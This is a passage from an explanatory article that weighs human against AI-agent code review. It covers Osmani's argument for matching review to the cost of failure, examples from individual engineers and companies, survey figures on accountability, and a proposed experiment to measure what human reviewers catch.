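The last argument is about accountability. An AI model can't answer a call at three in the morning or take responsibility for an outage, so Osmani wants a person to own every merge. Kerner reports that respondents to the LeadDev survey considered a case where one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Once the change is live, 48% would hold whoever asked for it accountable, and 14% the approver.

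### Osmani: review according to the cost of failure

Osmani thinks much of the disagreement comes from people who work on different kinds of software giving each other advice. He says the right amount of review depends on what happens if the code breaks, how long the code will last, and how many people need to understand it. A developer working alone on a prototype with no users can rely on good tests and let AI do nearly all the reviewing, but a large company with an old codebase and many customers can't.

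The same applies within a company. Osmani would give a change to a settings file an automatic check and a quick look. A change to payments would need tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check, and approval from a person responsible for that system. In terms of the formula above, he uses *L* to decide whether *c* is justified.

Osmani's example of someone who has gone furthest in replacing human review is Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who ships about 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reviewing code. Chen runs 20 to 30 agents at once, writes detailed plans before they start, and has an automatic gate check the code before it merges. The planning means a person has at least thought about what each change is for. But Chen works alone and has no decade-old system to maintain, so Osmani warns teams with many users against copying the method.

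Osmani also describes an engineer who ran four AI reviewers on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places they flagged in the code, 93.4% were flagged by just one reviewer and none by all four. Osmani takes this as a reason to use reviewers that differ from one another. The four did produce different comments, but some may have been false alarms. The result also can't show how many bugs all four missed, which matters most when deciding whether a person should also review the code.

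Other teams divide the work in similar ways. In an October article quoted by Willison (2026), Osmani and two co-authors discuss how Anthropic's Claude Code team reviews code. They argue that asking whether a person read the code is an imprecise substitute for asking what could go wrong and which check would catch it. Willison reports that the team still reviews critical changes by hand but relies increasingly on automated review for the outer layers of the product. At CodeRabbit, most low-risk changes ship without human review. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and anyone who ships risky changes without asking for a review has to go through human reviewers until their record improves.

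The weakness of this approach is that someone has to recognise a risky change in advance. In the LeadDev survey, 68% said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. Automatic rules can help, but a rule based on size would miss the one-character change to the shipping fee. Greiler's *SCOPE* proposes that the team decide how much oversight a change needs before anyone builds it, record the decision, and revisit it as they learn more. This leaves the judgement to people who know what the change is for, but it adds a meeting or a form to work that agents have made fast.

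### Where the two sides differ

Monperrus and Osmani agree on more than their titles suggest. Both would let agents handle most routine checking but would keep human review for changes where a mistake could do serious harm. Their remaining disagreements are of two kinds.

| Disagreement | Monperrus | The case for keeping people | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many costly faults would only a person catch? | Few, and the number is falling | Enough to justify review where failure is expensive | Factual |
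| Will agents ask for help when they need it? | Training can make their stated confidence reliable | Agents can share a mistake and all be confident | Factual |
| Can a team understand its code without reviewing it? | Yes, with explanations, mentoring and pair programming | Review is one of the main ways people learn the code | Factual |
| Does every merge need a person who answers for it? | Only some do, such as high-risk or regulated changes | Yes | Responsibility |

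A large company could answer the first question with an experiment. It would send a random half of the low-risk changes its agents had approved to human reviewers as well, then count the faults that surfaced in each half over the following months. If human review cut the share of faulty changes from 3.2% to 1.6%, as in the earlier example, about 1,400 changes in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Cloudflare handles more than that in two days. The real difference might be smaller, and some faults take longer to appear, so a careful experiment would need more changes and more time.

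No experiment can show who should be responsible for a change. Even if agents made fewer mistakes than people, a customer who lost money would still want someone to put it right. The company would have to choose whether to hold responsible the developer who requested the change, the person who approved the merge or the team that set the merge rules. If it chooses the developer, as nearly half of the LeadDev respondents would, that developer needs enough time to check the work and the authority to stop the merge.
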